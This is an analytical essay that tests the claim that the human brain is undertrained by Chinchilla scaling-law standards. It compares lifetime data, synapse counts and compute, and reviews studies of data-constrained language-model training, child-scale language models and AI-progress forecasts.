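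The gain varies from 3.7 to 5.7 orders of magnitude for parameter counts between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵. The plausible data counts span a much wider range.

### How much data does a lifetime supply?

Davidson and Houlden count one data point per second for 30 years. They don't subtract sleep, but doing so would raise the gain by less than 0.2 OOMs. The choice of one per second matters more, and nothing in the Chinchilla study supports it. The table shows how some alternatives would change the gain, again with 10¹⁴ synapses.

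| What counts as data | Data points in 30 years | Gain (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Words heard or read, at 30,000 a day | 3 × 10⁸ | 5.2 |
| Seconds | 10⁹ | 4.7 |
| Information in behaviour, at 10 bits per second | 4 × 10⁹ | 4.1 |
| Cycles from perception to action, at 5 to 10 per second | 5 × 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 3.7 to 4.0 |
| New visual scenes, at 500 tokens per second | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2.0 |
| Raw sensation, at 10 million bits per second | 6 × 10¹⁴ | almost 0 |

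Words are the closest match to a language model's tokens, and people encounter far fewer of them than a model does. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would read about 10 billion words. That is less than a hundredth of the number of tokens Chinchilla was trained on, and a realistic figure is far lower.

But counting only words as data and every synapse as a parameter is inconsistent, because most of the brain isn't devoted to language. The specialised language areas make up perhaps 6% of the cortex, or around 10¹² synapses. Comparing a person's 300 million words with only those synapses reduces the gain from 5.2 to 3.2 OOMs. A fair comparison would also account for how much people learn about language from seeing and doing things.

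Counting everything the senses deliver as training data leads to the opposite conclusion, that the brain is close to compute-optimal and the gain is only a few percent. By one common estimate, about 10 million bits reach the brain every second, or 10¹⁶ bits in 30 years. Recording which token comes next in a text takes roughly 16 bits, so this is equivalent to about 6 × 10¹⁴ tokens, or six for every synapse.

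Gwern finds this count unconvincing because most sensory input is repetitive and easy to predict. A person looking at a computer screen receives millions of bits each second but learns almost nothing new from them. Estimates of the information in an image are usually equivalent to a few hundred or a thousand tokens, and fairly small models can learn to generate images. Text-to-image systems often use a larger network to understand the description than to produce the picture. Gwern also points to deaf or blind people, who miss much of the usual sensory input and can do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems).

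This is a good reason to reject the raw bit count, but it doesn't justify one data point per second. If an image is worth 500 tokens and a person sees one really new scene every minute, a lifetime contains about 8 billion tokens of vision and the gain is 3.7 OOMs. With a new scene every second, the gain is 2.0 OOMs. Text is also redundant, so removing only the brain's repetition would be unfair. Chinchilla's error of 1.97 equals about 2.8 bits per token, so most of each token's 16 bits were predictable after training.

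Human behaviour gives a much smaller count. In 2024 the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second when typing, speaking or competing in memory contests. Thirty years at that rate gives 10¹⁰ bits. Dividing by E, the irreducible part of the error in text, which is about 2.6 bits per token, gives roughly 4 billion tokens, close to Davidson and Houlden's figure. But the brain may learn faster than a person can respond. Someone can watch a street for a minute without doing anything and still learn a good deal about how people and cars move.

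### What is one data point?

A more basic objection is that the ratio of data to parameters depends on the unit. Hoffmann's team counted tokens, but they could just as well have counted passages of 1,000 tokens, about as much as older language models read at once. The formula would have the same form and make the same predictions. Only B would change, from 2,085 to 167, because each data point would contain 1,000 times as much text. The best ratio would be 0.02 data points per parameter instead of 20.

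The ratio of 20 therefore cannot be applied to a brain until someone converts seconds of experience into tokens. The gain is 4.7 OOMs if one second counts as one token and 1.7 OOMs if it counts as one passage, and the formula does not determine which conversion to use.

Even identical units wouldn't fully solve the problem, because two kinds of learner could have the same exponents, and so improve in the same proportions, while needing very different amounts of data for a given size. The gain depends on how far the brain falls short of its own best ratio of data to size. Suppose that ratio was one second of experience for every 1,000 synapses. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would then need 10¹¹ seconds, so a human lifetime would be short by a factor of 100 instead of two million. With exponents similar to Chinchilla's, the gain would be about a factor of five.

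Both brains and machines can be measured in bits, but that doesn't settle how much of their data is redundant. At five bits per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses can store 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. A lifetime of raw sensation supplies 20 times that capacity, while a lifetime of behaviour, at 10 bits per second, supplies only 1/50,000 of it. Chinchilla had about three or four bits of unpredictable text for each bit of storage, counting 16 bits per parameter. So the brain has either more data for its size than Chinchilla or vastly less, depending on how much of sensation counts as new information.

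In the 6 × N × D rule, every token uses every parameter, so a principled choice of data point for a brain could be the amount of activity that uses each synapse about once. The average neuron fires roughly once a second, which would support Davidson and Houlden's count. The fastest neurons fire several hundred times a second, so a count based on peak rates would be closer to 10¹¹·⁵, giving a gain of about 2 OOMs. A full cycle of perceiving, planning and acting takes 100 to 200 milliseconds, which suggests 5 to 10 data points per second.

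This definition makes the brain's compute comparable with a model's, but it measures how much work the brain does, while the data term in the formula concerns how much the learner gains from that work. In a second when every synapse is active once, a brain could learn as much as a language model learns from one token, or from a thousand.

### The brain's compute as a check

Davidson and Houlden also estimate the brain's training compute directly. They assume 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP in total. The rule of 6 × N × D gives 6 × 10²³ for the same brain. The two estimates are close, but they aren't independent, because both are based on about 10¹⁴ synapses that are each active roughly once a second.

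The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of Carlsmith's methods multiplies the number of signals that cross synapses each second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵, by 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain with the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. These are estimates of what a computer would need to do the brain's work, not measurements of how many operations a brain performs.

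Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain comes to 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP over 30 years. If the equal-error model takes 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, the gain is between 2.9 and 6.9 OOMs, even with the data count held at 10⁹. Part of this uncertainty cancels out in Davidson and Houlden's larger estimate. They assume that the first AI systems able to automate AI research will take 10²⁸ FLOP to train, which is 4 OOMs more than a human lifetime. If the brain uses ten times more compute than they assume, the gap between those systems and the brain shrinks by one OOM, and the room for improvement beyond the brain grows by one OOM.

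The compute estimate also means that high data counts weaken the argument much more than the table of gains suggests, because the table assumes that each extra data point adds to the brain's training compute. At 1,000 data points per second, the rule of 6 × N × D gives a lifetime total of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the top of Carlsmith's range. A brain could take in that much data with less compute if only a small share of its synapses responded to each data point. Some language models similarly contain many specialised sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token, so training them takes much less compute than their total size would suggest.

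If the brain's lifetime compute is 10²⁴ FLOP however much data it receives, the gain shrinks about twice as fast:

| Data points per second | Gain if compute rises with data (OOMs) | Gain if lifetime compute is 10²⁴ FLOP (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | −1.1 |

A negative gain means that the brain reaches its level of error with less compute than a language model with the best balance of size and data would need. With compute held fixed, the gain falls to zero at around 300 data points per second. That is fewer than the tokens in a single image, by the estimates Gwern cites, so the formula would give no gain for a person who takes in one new scene per second.

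## Does a scaling law fitted to language models hold for brains?

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to one type of network, the transformer, trained on text. To apply it to a brain, a forecaster has to assume that brains follow a law with the same form, exponents and constants. Each assumption supports a different part of the argument.

### What each part of the law supports

If brains share only the form of the law, with one error term for size and another for data, then any amount of compute still has a best split between size and data, and a brain can miss it. The evolutionary pressures towards large brains and short childhoods suggest that a brain that missed it would be too large for the data it gets. But the form alone is not enough to calculate the shortfall in data, and it is also compatible with a brain that has the best split.

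The exponents determine how much compute an imbalance wastes. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that all current language models have exponents of about one third, while the constants vary with architecture and data. Writing c_N and c_D for the constants:

avoidable error = c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3)

best ratio of data to parameters = (c_D/c_N)³

Suppose a brain has s times less data than its own best ratio requires. Its data term is then r = s^(1/3) times as large as its size term. In the cheapest network with the same error the two terms are equal, which gives:

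gain = ((1 + r)² / 4r)³

| Shortfall of data (s) | Gain in training compute |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 10 | 1.5× |
| 100 | 5× |
| 1,000 | 28× |
| 10,000 | 200× |
| 2,000,000 | 33,000× |

The bottom row is close to the 49,000 obtained with the replication's slightly different exponents. If brains share the scaling law's form and exponents, this table applies to them too, but nobody can tell which row they are in without knowing the constants.

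The constants have a large effect because the formula cubes their ratio. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point with exponents of 0.35, where the 20-to-1 rule requires B to be about 2.85 times A. With exponents of one third, the rule requires c_D to be 2.7 times c_N. If the ratio of c_D to c_N were 126 times smaller for brains, 10⁹ data points would be exactly right for 10¹⁴ synapses and the gain would be zero.

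There is little reason to expect even the exponents to carry over to brains. Liu and Gore trace the data exponent to the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, and the size exponent to how transformers pack many features into a limited width and average out errors across layers. Brains don't have transformer layers, and nobody knows whether anything in a brain affects learning the way a softmax does. The universal exponent is still a hypothesis even for artificial networks.

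A scaling law for brains may even have a different form from one for language models. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) studied vocabulary in 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months and in GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Frank estimated an exponent for how quickly evidence about words builds up, where 1 means that an hour of listening counts the same at any age. The estimates were near 1 for the models and between 10.6 and 13.3 for the children. At 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds that the child says a given word by about 1,500.

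Part of this acceleration comes from maturation, since memory and processing speed improve in the first three years. Children also use the words they know to work out new ones. To the extent that this second cause explains the acceleration, additional experience helps a child more than the Chinchilla formula implies, and a short childhood is a greater handicap. Frank's data, which come from parents' reports, can't separate the two causes.

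### How much the best ratio varies among artificial networks

The best ratio of training tokens to parameters varies even among language models, so 20 to 1 isn't a constant. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of about 10 to 12 on two large collections of web text. The ratio stayed in that range as compute grew and across different methods of selecting documents. Applying it to a brain would roughly halve the claimed gain.

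Changing the type of model can push the ratio the other way. *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) describes 262 models that handle three types of data and learn by filling in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. Its fitted curve puts the best amount of training data for a 20-billion-parameter model at about 2 trillion tokens, or 100 per parameter. The best ratio fell by about 30% for each tenfold increase in size, so extending the trend to 10¹⁴ parameters gives about 26. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026), which covers models trained on written descriptions of molecules, also found that the best ratio fell steadily with more compute, at a rate that depended on the notation used for the molecules.

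Images and sound matter more for the comparison with brains, because most of a person's experience isn't text. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) fitted separate laws for text and images in models trained on both. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) added audio, in 268 runs with models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. The table shows how to spend ten times more compute, according to each study. Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token.

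| Data and type of model | Study | Growth in parameters | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, dense | *Beyond Language Modeling* | 3.0× | 3.4× |
| Images, dense | *Beyond Language Modeling* | 2.3× | 4.3× |
| Text, sparse | *Beyond Language Modeling* | 2.6× | 3.9× |
| Images, sparse | *Beyond Language Modeling* | 2.3× | 4.4× |
| Text, sparse | Khandelwal and colleagues | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| Images, sparse | Khandelwal and colleagues | 3.2× | 3.2× |
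| Audio, sparse | Khandelwal and colleagues | 4.2× | 2.4× |

These seemingly small differences compound over a long extrapolation. For dense models, *Beyond Language Modeling* projects that the amount of data needed for images, relative to text, grows 14-fold between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters and 51-fold by 1 trillion. At 10¹⁴ parameters the factor would be about 700, which would make a brain's visual areas look even more undertrained. The audio result points in the opposite direction, because the best ratio for audio would fall about 85-fold between 1 billion and 10¹⁴ parameters.

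The studies also disagree about images, and Khandelwal and colleagues cite an earlier audio study in which data should grow faster than parameters. They suggest that their own result differs because their models are sparse and their recordings denser, and warn that their constants probably depend on how they convert images and sound into tokens. Their exponents for images, about 0.5, also fit poorly with a universal value of one third.

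Among networks that people have trained, the measured ratios mostly lie within a factor of ten of one another, and none is near the 0.00001 data points per parameter at which the brain would be in balance. This supports the argument only weakly, because nearly all of these networks are transformers and all learn by the same basic algorithm. They provide little evidence about how far a very different learner could depart from 20 to 1.

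### How a brain's learning differs

In the formula above, more informative experience reduces c_D, which lowers the best ratio of data to size and makes the brain look less undertrained. Wasting synapses has the same effect by raising c_N, because the learner then needs more synapses.

A brain begins with some inherited structure, whereas a language model's parameters begin as random numbers. That structure should reduce the amount of experience a child needs and so lower the best ratio of data to parameters. The genome limits how much structure a brain can inherit. It has about three billion letters, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, but most of it is repetitive or has no known function, so at most about 10⁹ bits are available to specify the whole body, including the brain. In a decades-long debate among linguists, Noam Chomsky held that children hear too little to learn grammar without innate constraints.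 Language models learn grammar without such constraints, but from far more text.

The learning rule probably differs as well. Language models use backpropagation, which traces an error backwards to calculate how much every parameter contributed to it. A synapse seems to have access only to local signals, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that every local learning rule proposed since 1949 has at best roughly matched backpropagation. The best ratio of data to parameters would be higher if the brain's rule learns less from each experience, which would make the brain more undertrained, and lower if the rule leaves many synapses poorly adjusted.

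People also choose much of what they learn from, and encounter it roughly in order of difficulty. In theory, a learner that picks its own examples can reduce its error exponentially with more data, which is much faster than any power law. The best ratio of data to parameters would then be far lower than Chinchilla's. The essay on catapulting expresses doubt that children benefit this much, since they will watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game almost at random.

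Experiments with small models suggest that the choice of training data matters more than its order. The BabyLM Challenge is an annual contest to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that selecting examples by the model's own uncertainty or learning progress worked much better than lesson plans designed by people. The content of the data can also greatly affect a narrow skill. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026), a model with 124 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens with a few targeted additions, scored 78.9% on one test of grammar. Llama-3 70B, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6% on the same test, about what guessing would give.

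During sleep, the brain replays patterns of waking activity. This resembles training on the same data again, so it adds effective data and makes the brain less undertrained. If brains benefit from repetition only as much as artificial networks do, the effect is small. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a second pass over images was worth 63% of a pass over new ones, a third 23% and a fifth 3%. Endless repetition would be worth about as much as having twice the data for images, or 2.8 times the data for audio. Text tolerates more repetition, but none of these gains approaches a factor of two million. Replay would have to do something other than repeat, such as recombining memories into new situations, to close much of the gap.

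Finally, people learn from teachers, which should make each hour of experience more valuable and lower the best ratio of data to parameters. The evidence from small models is mixed. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a larger model graded stories written by a small one. Charpentier and colleagues report that less than a million words of this interaction improved the small model's storytelling about as much as training on 100 million words. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), models trained on dialogue and then on feedback did worse than the baseline on most tests. They scored at most 56% on a grammar test where the baseline scored 72%. Teaching also isn't unique to people, because the text that language models read is full of people's conclusions.

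Most of these differences would lower the best ratio of data to parameters or add to the brain's effective data, so the Chinchilla rule probably overstates how undertrained the brain is, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Was evolution the real training run?

A different objection is that counting only one lifetime of data leaves out the hundreds of millions of years over which brains evolved. On this view, a newborn's brain is more like a trained model that needs some final adjustment, and most of the data it seems to lack came from its ancestors' evolution.

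The usual reply is that evolution can't have passed on anything like a trained network, because the genome is too small to store one. The brain's synapses can hold about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, some 500,000 times more than the genome's 10⁹ bits. Chinchilla's parameters take about 10¹² bits at 16 bits each, so even a language model from 2022 wouldn't fit in the genome. A child must therefore learn almost all the detail from experience.

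The reply is convincing about learned content, but the genome could still encode a good learning algorithm. The code that defines and trains a language model is tiny compared with the finished model, and the genome could easily hold the biological equivalent: a wiring plan, a rule for changing synapses, a set of drives and a timetable for development. If evolution found a very good algorithm, the brain would learn more from each experience than a transformer does. That would change the constants of the brain's scaling law, and perhaps its exponents, without adding any data, so whether the brain is short of data by its own standard would remain an open question.

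Counting evolution's whole search as training compute would also bias the comparison against brains, unless a language model's total included the compute used on all the failed designs that AI researchers tried before it.

### Children and models with the same amount of language

The most direct way to compare learning efficiency is to train a model on about as much language as a child gets. Frank puts the upper limit for a child at 30 to 40 million words by age three, and *Once Upon a Time* estimates 100 million to 1 billion by age 13.

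Entrants to the third BabyLM Challenge could train on at most 100 million or 10 million words, with about ten passes through them. The organisers received 32 models and scored them on grammar, knowledge of the world, keeping track of objects in a story, and several other language tasks. The winners below had the best language scores in the contest, and GPT-BERT was the previous year's winning design.

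| Model | Average language score, 100 million words | Average language score, 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (baseline) | 55.4 | 49.1 |
| GPT-BERT (strongest baseline) | 63.0 | 57.3 |
| Winning entry | 58.4 | 58.3 |

The two baselines scored only about six points lower when trained on a tenth of the data. The grammar test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one detail and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct one. Some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All of them scored below people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. A separate study found that they were well behind children at judging whether a speaker was being suitably informative or relevant.

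Other work finds the same unevenness. In *Baby Scale* (2026), models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months of age improved acceptably on grammar with more data. They improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the BabyLM winners and similar models and concludes that they generally fall short of people even on grammar.

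Bazin and colleagues add that the contest favours models more than it appears to. A child hears each sentence once, while most of these models were trained on the data between three and ten times. Much of the training text isn't speech, and only about a tenth of the 2024 winner's data was speech directed at children. On the other hand, a child can see, touch and ask about the things that people mention. Giving the models pictures hasn't closed the gap. The only entry in the 2025 image track scored 49.0 on the language tasks, below both baselines, although the organisers suspect that the image data they supplied lowered its score.

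Children also have far larger networks, but under the Chinchilla formula this explains little. For a model with 120 million parameters, about the size of GPT-BERT, a single pass through 100 million tokens leaves an avoidable error of 3.2. Only 0.75 of that comes from the model's limited size, and the rest comes from the limited data. If people do much better with the same amount of language, they either learn a lot about language from other experience or follow a different law.

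*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* questions whether the gap is as general as it seems. The essay cites narrow comparisons in which networks learned about as efficiently as brains, including one between chicks raised in virtual reality and a transformer trained on similar views. If that holds more widely, the human advantage comes less from a better basic algorithm and more from how people combine and select what they learn.

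### Short of data, or on a better law?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has also worked in neuroscience, offers two explanations for the brain's low ratio of data to synapses. Data may limit human intelligence, in which case evolution had to keep adding synapses for smaller and smaller benefits, leaving the brain far from its optimum. Or the brain may learn much more from each piece of data than language models do, and so follow a different scaling law in which data matters less. He treats these as ends of a spectrum and leans towards the second, combined with some excess of synapses.

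Millidge has four reasons, none of which he considers decisive:

- People and animals can seek out what they need to learn, including rare events that a model reading random text would almost never meet.
- If data was the bottleneck, evolution was under enormous pressure to use it efficiently. AI developers were limited mainly by compute until recently, so they had less reason to work on this.
- Visual and auditory areas have grown much more across species than the amount of sight and sound they take in.
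- People need fewer examples than AI systems on many tasks.

The growth of the sensory areas is the best of these four reasons, because it bears directly on the balance between size and data. The other three show at most that brains use data well, and a learner that uses data well can still have too little of it.

A better scaling law would make the brain less undertrained only if it shrank the data term of the formula more than the size term. If the brain's algorithm made both terms ten times smaller than a transformer's, people would learn far more from the same experience, but c_D/c_N and the best ratio of data to synapses would not change, so the brain would be as undertrained as before. To remove a two-million-fold shortfall, the data term would have to shrink 126 times more than the size term. The evolutionary pressures towards a large brain and a short childhood also apply whichever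 law brains follow.

Some undertraining is therefore likely even if Millidge is right, but correcting a modest amount would bring little gain. The low end of Davidson and Houlden's range is a tenfold gain. With exponents of one third, a gain that large requires the brain to have about 270 times less data than is optimal under its own scaling law.

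## Is a large brain with little data wasteful, or is that why it learns quickly?

The Chinchilla rule assumes that more training data is always available. An animal's lifespan fixes how much data it gets, so it can improve only by having a larger brain or by learning more from the same experience. The best network for a learner with fixed data is larger than the Chinchilla-optimal one, and it will look undertrained by that standard even if nothing is wrong with it.

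The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how large the network should be. For a billion data points, the compute-optimal network has 50 million parameters. Its avoidable error is about 2.08 by Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, split almost evenly between the size term and the data term. Enlarging the network shrinks only the size term, so it can cut the avoidable error by at most about half. A network with 38 billion parameters achieves nine tenths of that reduction. This is 750 times the compute-optimal size, but still about 2,700 times smaller than a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses.

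However, Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to models trained only once on their text. A brain can replay its memories, and a developer who runs short of text can train on the same text again. Several teams have since studied training with scarce data and plentiful compute.

### Many passes over the same text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over their data. The first few repeats were almost as good as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times had an error only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. The team described the declining value of further repeats with a formula:

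effective data = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Over the first 15 repeats, a repeated token is worth about 63% of a new one on average. Even unlimited repetition is worth no more than one pass through 16 times as much unique text.

Larger models also helped. For 100 million tokens, the compute-optimal model for a single pass has about 7 million parameters. Using 20 to 60 times as many parameters, and a similar number of passes, gave the lowest error, less than half that of the single-pass model. This took thousands of times more compute (the team's figure is about 7,000). The best model for this fixed supply of text had between 0.2 and 0.7 tokens per parameter, far below Chinchilla's 20. Beyond that point, models overfitted, memorising their training text and becoming worse at predicting new text.

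### Larger models and ensembles

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that much of this overfitting was avoidable. They gave their models only 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so discourages memorisation. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change the error kept falling as the models grew, up to 140 times more parameters per token than Chinchilla recommends:

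error = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters

The exponent is about three times Chinchilla's, so the first increases in size help a lot, but the benefit soon runs out. At 1.4 billion parameters, the model's error is already within 0.04 of what an infinitely large model would reach. The fits imply that enlarging a 300-million-parameter model without limit would help only as much as training it on about 1.5 times as much text.

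Ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained models, did better. An ensemble of just three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size, possibly because the data contains several useful cues and each model happens to learn different ones. The estimated limit for ensembles as both the number and size of their models grow was 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the standard method.

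In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) built ensembles with less compute. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and saved a copy of the model at every low point. Each new copy also learned from the predictions of the one before. The table shows each approach's gain in data efficiency, which is how many times more text the study's baseline would need to perform as well. The last column compares the training compute with that of a Chinchilla-optimal model making one pass over the same text.

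| Method | Unique tokens | Passes | Data efficiency | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 1.4 billion parameters (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | 8 | 2.1× | 1,100× |
| Five such models | 200 million | about 16 each | 3.75× | 11,000× |
| Eight models, 1.8 billion parameters each (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million | 32 each | 10× | 92,000× |
| Saved copies of 1.8-billion-parameter models | 100 million | 256 in total | 12× | 92,000× |
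| The same method, run for longer | 100 million | 960 in total | 12.9× | 350,000× |

The compute figures for the saved copies leave out the compute needed to generate the earlier copies' predictions, which adds as much as a third. The two teams also used different baselines, so their gains aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a tenfold improvement in data efficiency has required tens of thousands of times more compute, and the last step took nearly four times the compute for an 8% improvement.

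Kim and colleagues also tried the approach on a more practical task, giving an existing model with 3 billion parameters further training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the usual settings averaged 39.2%.

Other changes to training have brought smaller gains. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, made models predict each passage a second time with some of its words hidden. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, but used roughly twice the compute per step. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, adjusted the parameters after smaller batches of text and rearranged the documents on every pass. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on a billion tokens, could then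 benefit from 32 passes instead of 8, and its error fell from 3.12 to 2.95. But small batches make it harder to divide the work among many chips, and Min estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens could take more than 20 years.

A larger model helps little without suitable training. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) used the same training method for every model. For 500 million tokens, its fitted curves put the lowest error at 164 million parameters and about five passes through the data. Using more compute to add parameters or passes beyond that made the model worse. With a fixed supply of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

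These results support making a learner large when data is scarce, but they don't extend to a ratio of parameters to data as extreme as the one Davidson and Houlden attribute to the brain. The models in *q0* have 18 parameters per token, so they have 360 times less data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. If brains were short of data by the same factor, and had exponents of one third, correcting the imbalance would cut compute by a factor of only about 12. At one data point per second, the brain has over 5,000 times more parameters per data point than the *q0* models have per token. A person would have to take in about 6,000 data points per second for the ratios to match.

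### Does a larger network learn more from each example?

Cannell regards learning as a search through the circuits a network could form. On this view, a larger network searches more circuits at once and a smaller one can catch up by training for longer, so doubling the size and halving the training time makes little difference to final ability. However, Cannell considers the larger network's faster learning from new examples more important for human-level AI, because developers can add compute much more easily than they can find good data.

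There is good evidence that larger networks need fewer examples. Kaplan and colleagues found that a very large model reached a given error with almost 100 times less data than the smallest. The same pattern appears when models learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained two models this way with identical settings. The one with a trillion parameters scored 89% on a 2024 mathematics competition after 3,600 steps, while the one with 104 billion scored 72% after 5,200. But both had already learned from large amounts of text, so the larger model may have started out knowing more mathematics. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also reports that larger models learn more efficiently, but that efficiency approaches a limit as size increases.

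In Min's experiments, training a small model for longer on the same text did not bring it level with a larger one. Before the changes to how documents were arranged, a model with 153 million parameters reached its lowest error, 3.33, after 112 passes over a billion tokens, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 2.98 after 20 passes. The small model had used a little over half as much compute as the larger one, but further passes would have increased its error.

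In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) used equal compute to train a model with 2.2 billion parameters for 3 passes over 500 million tokens and one with 700 million parameters for 10 passes. The larger model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7, and the smaller one 20.4. Muennighoff and colleagues had earlier recommended smaller models and more passes, which Lovelace and colleagues attribute to a choice in the earlier analysis. The result supports Cannell's view that larger networks learn more from each example, and contradicts the idea that size and training time are interchangeable, at least when the extra training reuses the same data.

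Xu and colleagues found that increasing a model's size improved it less when data was scarce. In their experiments, cutting the supply of data from 400 million to 100 million tokens hurt large models more than small ones, whereas in the Chinchilla formula it would add the same amount of error to both. If brains behave the same way, a larger brain is a poor substitute for missing experience, even though it learns more from each example than a smaller brain would.

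### Gwern's hypothesis

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* develops Gwern's suspicion that the brain's excess size helps people to generalise, though Gwern rates the idea "unlikely". In this account, ordinary training quickly settles on a nearby solution made mostly of memorised facts and shortcuts, which predicts most text well but fails on unfamiliar problems. A simpler and more general solution may exist, but the parameters would have to change a lot to reach it.

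A very large network has many smooth routes between solutions. If its learning rate is high, large adjustments can "catapult" it out of one solution and towards a better one, but they also destroy detailed memories. Gwern thinks this could explain why people forget most of what they read and nearly all of their early childhood, yet generalise better than language models that can recite whole pages.

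The best evidence comes from tiny networks that learn arithmetic. They first memorise the training examples and fail on new ones. After much more training, some suddenly find a general method, which is called grokking. Stronger regularisation makes this more likely. Gwern also cites a theoretical argument that image classifiers need to be at least 100 times larger before small changes to an image stop fooling them. Extending this to language models gives a rough guess of 100 trillion parameters, about the number of synapses in a brain.

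Nobody has tested the full proposal, which combines a network of that size, a small and varied collection of text, and a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. Gwern thinks Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with it, since they also used large models, heavy regularisation and many passes. But Kim and colleagues reduced the learning rate for their larger models. Their fits also predict that better training reduces the data needed by a constant factor, while Gwern hopes to find a method that improves the exponent on difficult problems. Such an improvement might not show up in an average over ordinary text. The method in *q0* varies the learning rate in cycles, but its best results depend on averaging many copies, so they don't show that a single network has found a more general solution.

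The length of human childhood is another puzzle. If large networks learn more from each example, people ought to mature quickly, yet the most intelligent animals tend to have long childhoods. Gwern explains this by saying that catapulting takes many steps, which have to happen one after another. In that case a brain may need a long childhood even if it learns a lot from each experience.

### Counting the same gain twice

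If the brain learns quickly because it is large, the gains available to AI developers can't simply be added up. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden start from an AI system trained with 10²⁸ FLOP, count 4 orders of magnitude for matching the brain's efficiency, and then add 1 to 5 more for correcting the brain's undertraining. Their list of gains came partly from interviews about separate improvements, so its entries can easily overlap.

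The gains overlap because the first depends on an AI learning as much from a human lifetime of data as a person does. If that requires 10¹⁴ parameters, a developer who then shrinks the network loses part of the first gain. In the table, a developer reduces a brain-like network from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁰ parameters and gives it enough extra data to match a 30-year-old person. All rows except the first are illustrations.

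| Extra data needed for each tenfold cut in size | Experience needed in total | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.1× (Chinchilla formula) | 46 years | 6,500× |
| 1.8× | 300 years | 1,000× |
| 3.2× | 3,000 years | 100× |
| 5.6× | 30,000 years | 10× |
| 10× | 300,000 years | none |

The top row gives a saving of 3.8 orders of magnitude, which, added to the 4 from matching the brain, makes 7.8. If each tenfold cut requires 3.2 times more data, the saving is only 2 and the total is 6, so the first calculation counted 1.8 orders of magnitude twice. In the bottom row, size and training time are interchangeable, as Cannell believes, so correcting the undertraining saves nothing.

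The experiments on scarce data suggest that the true figure is closer to the top of the table. If enlarging a 300-million-parameter model without limit helps only as much as giving it 1.5 times as much text, then most of the brain's synapses would add little to its sample efficiency. But this assumes that brains benefit from size in the same way as these models, and if Gwern is right, brains benefit much more.

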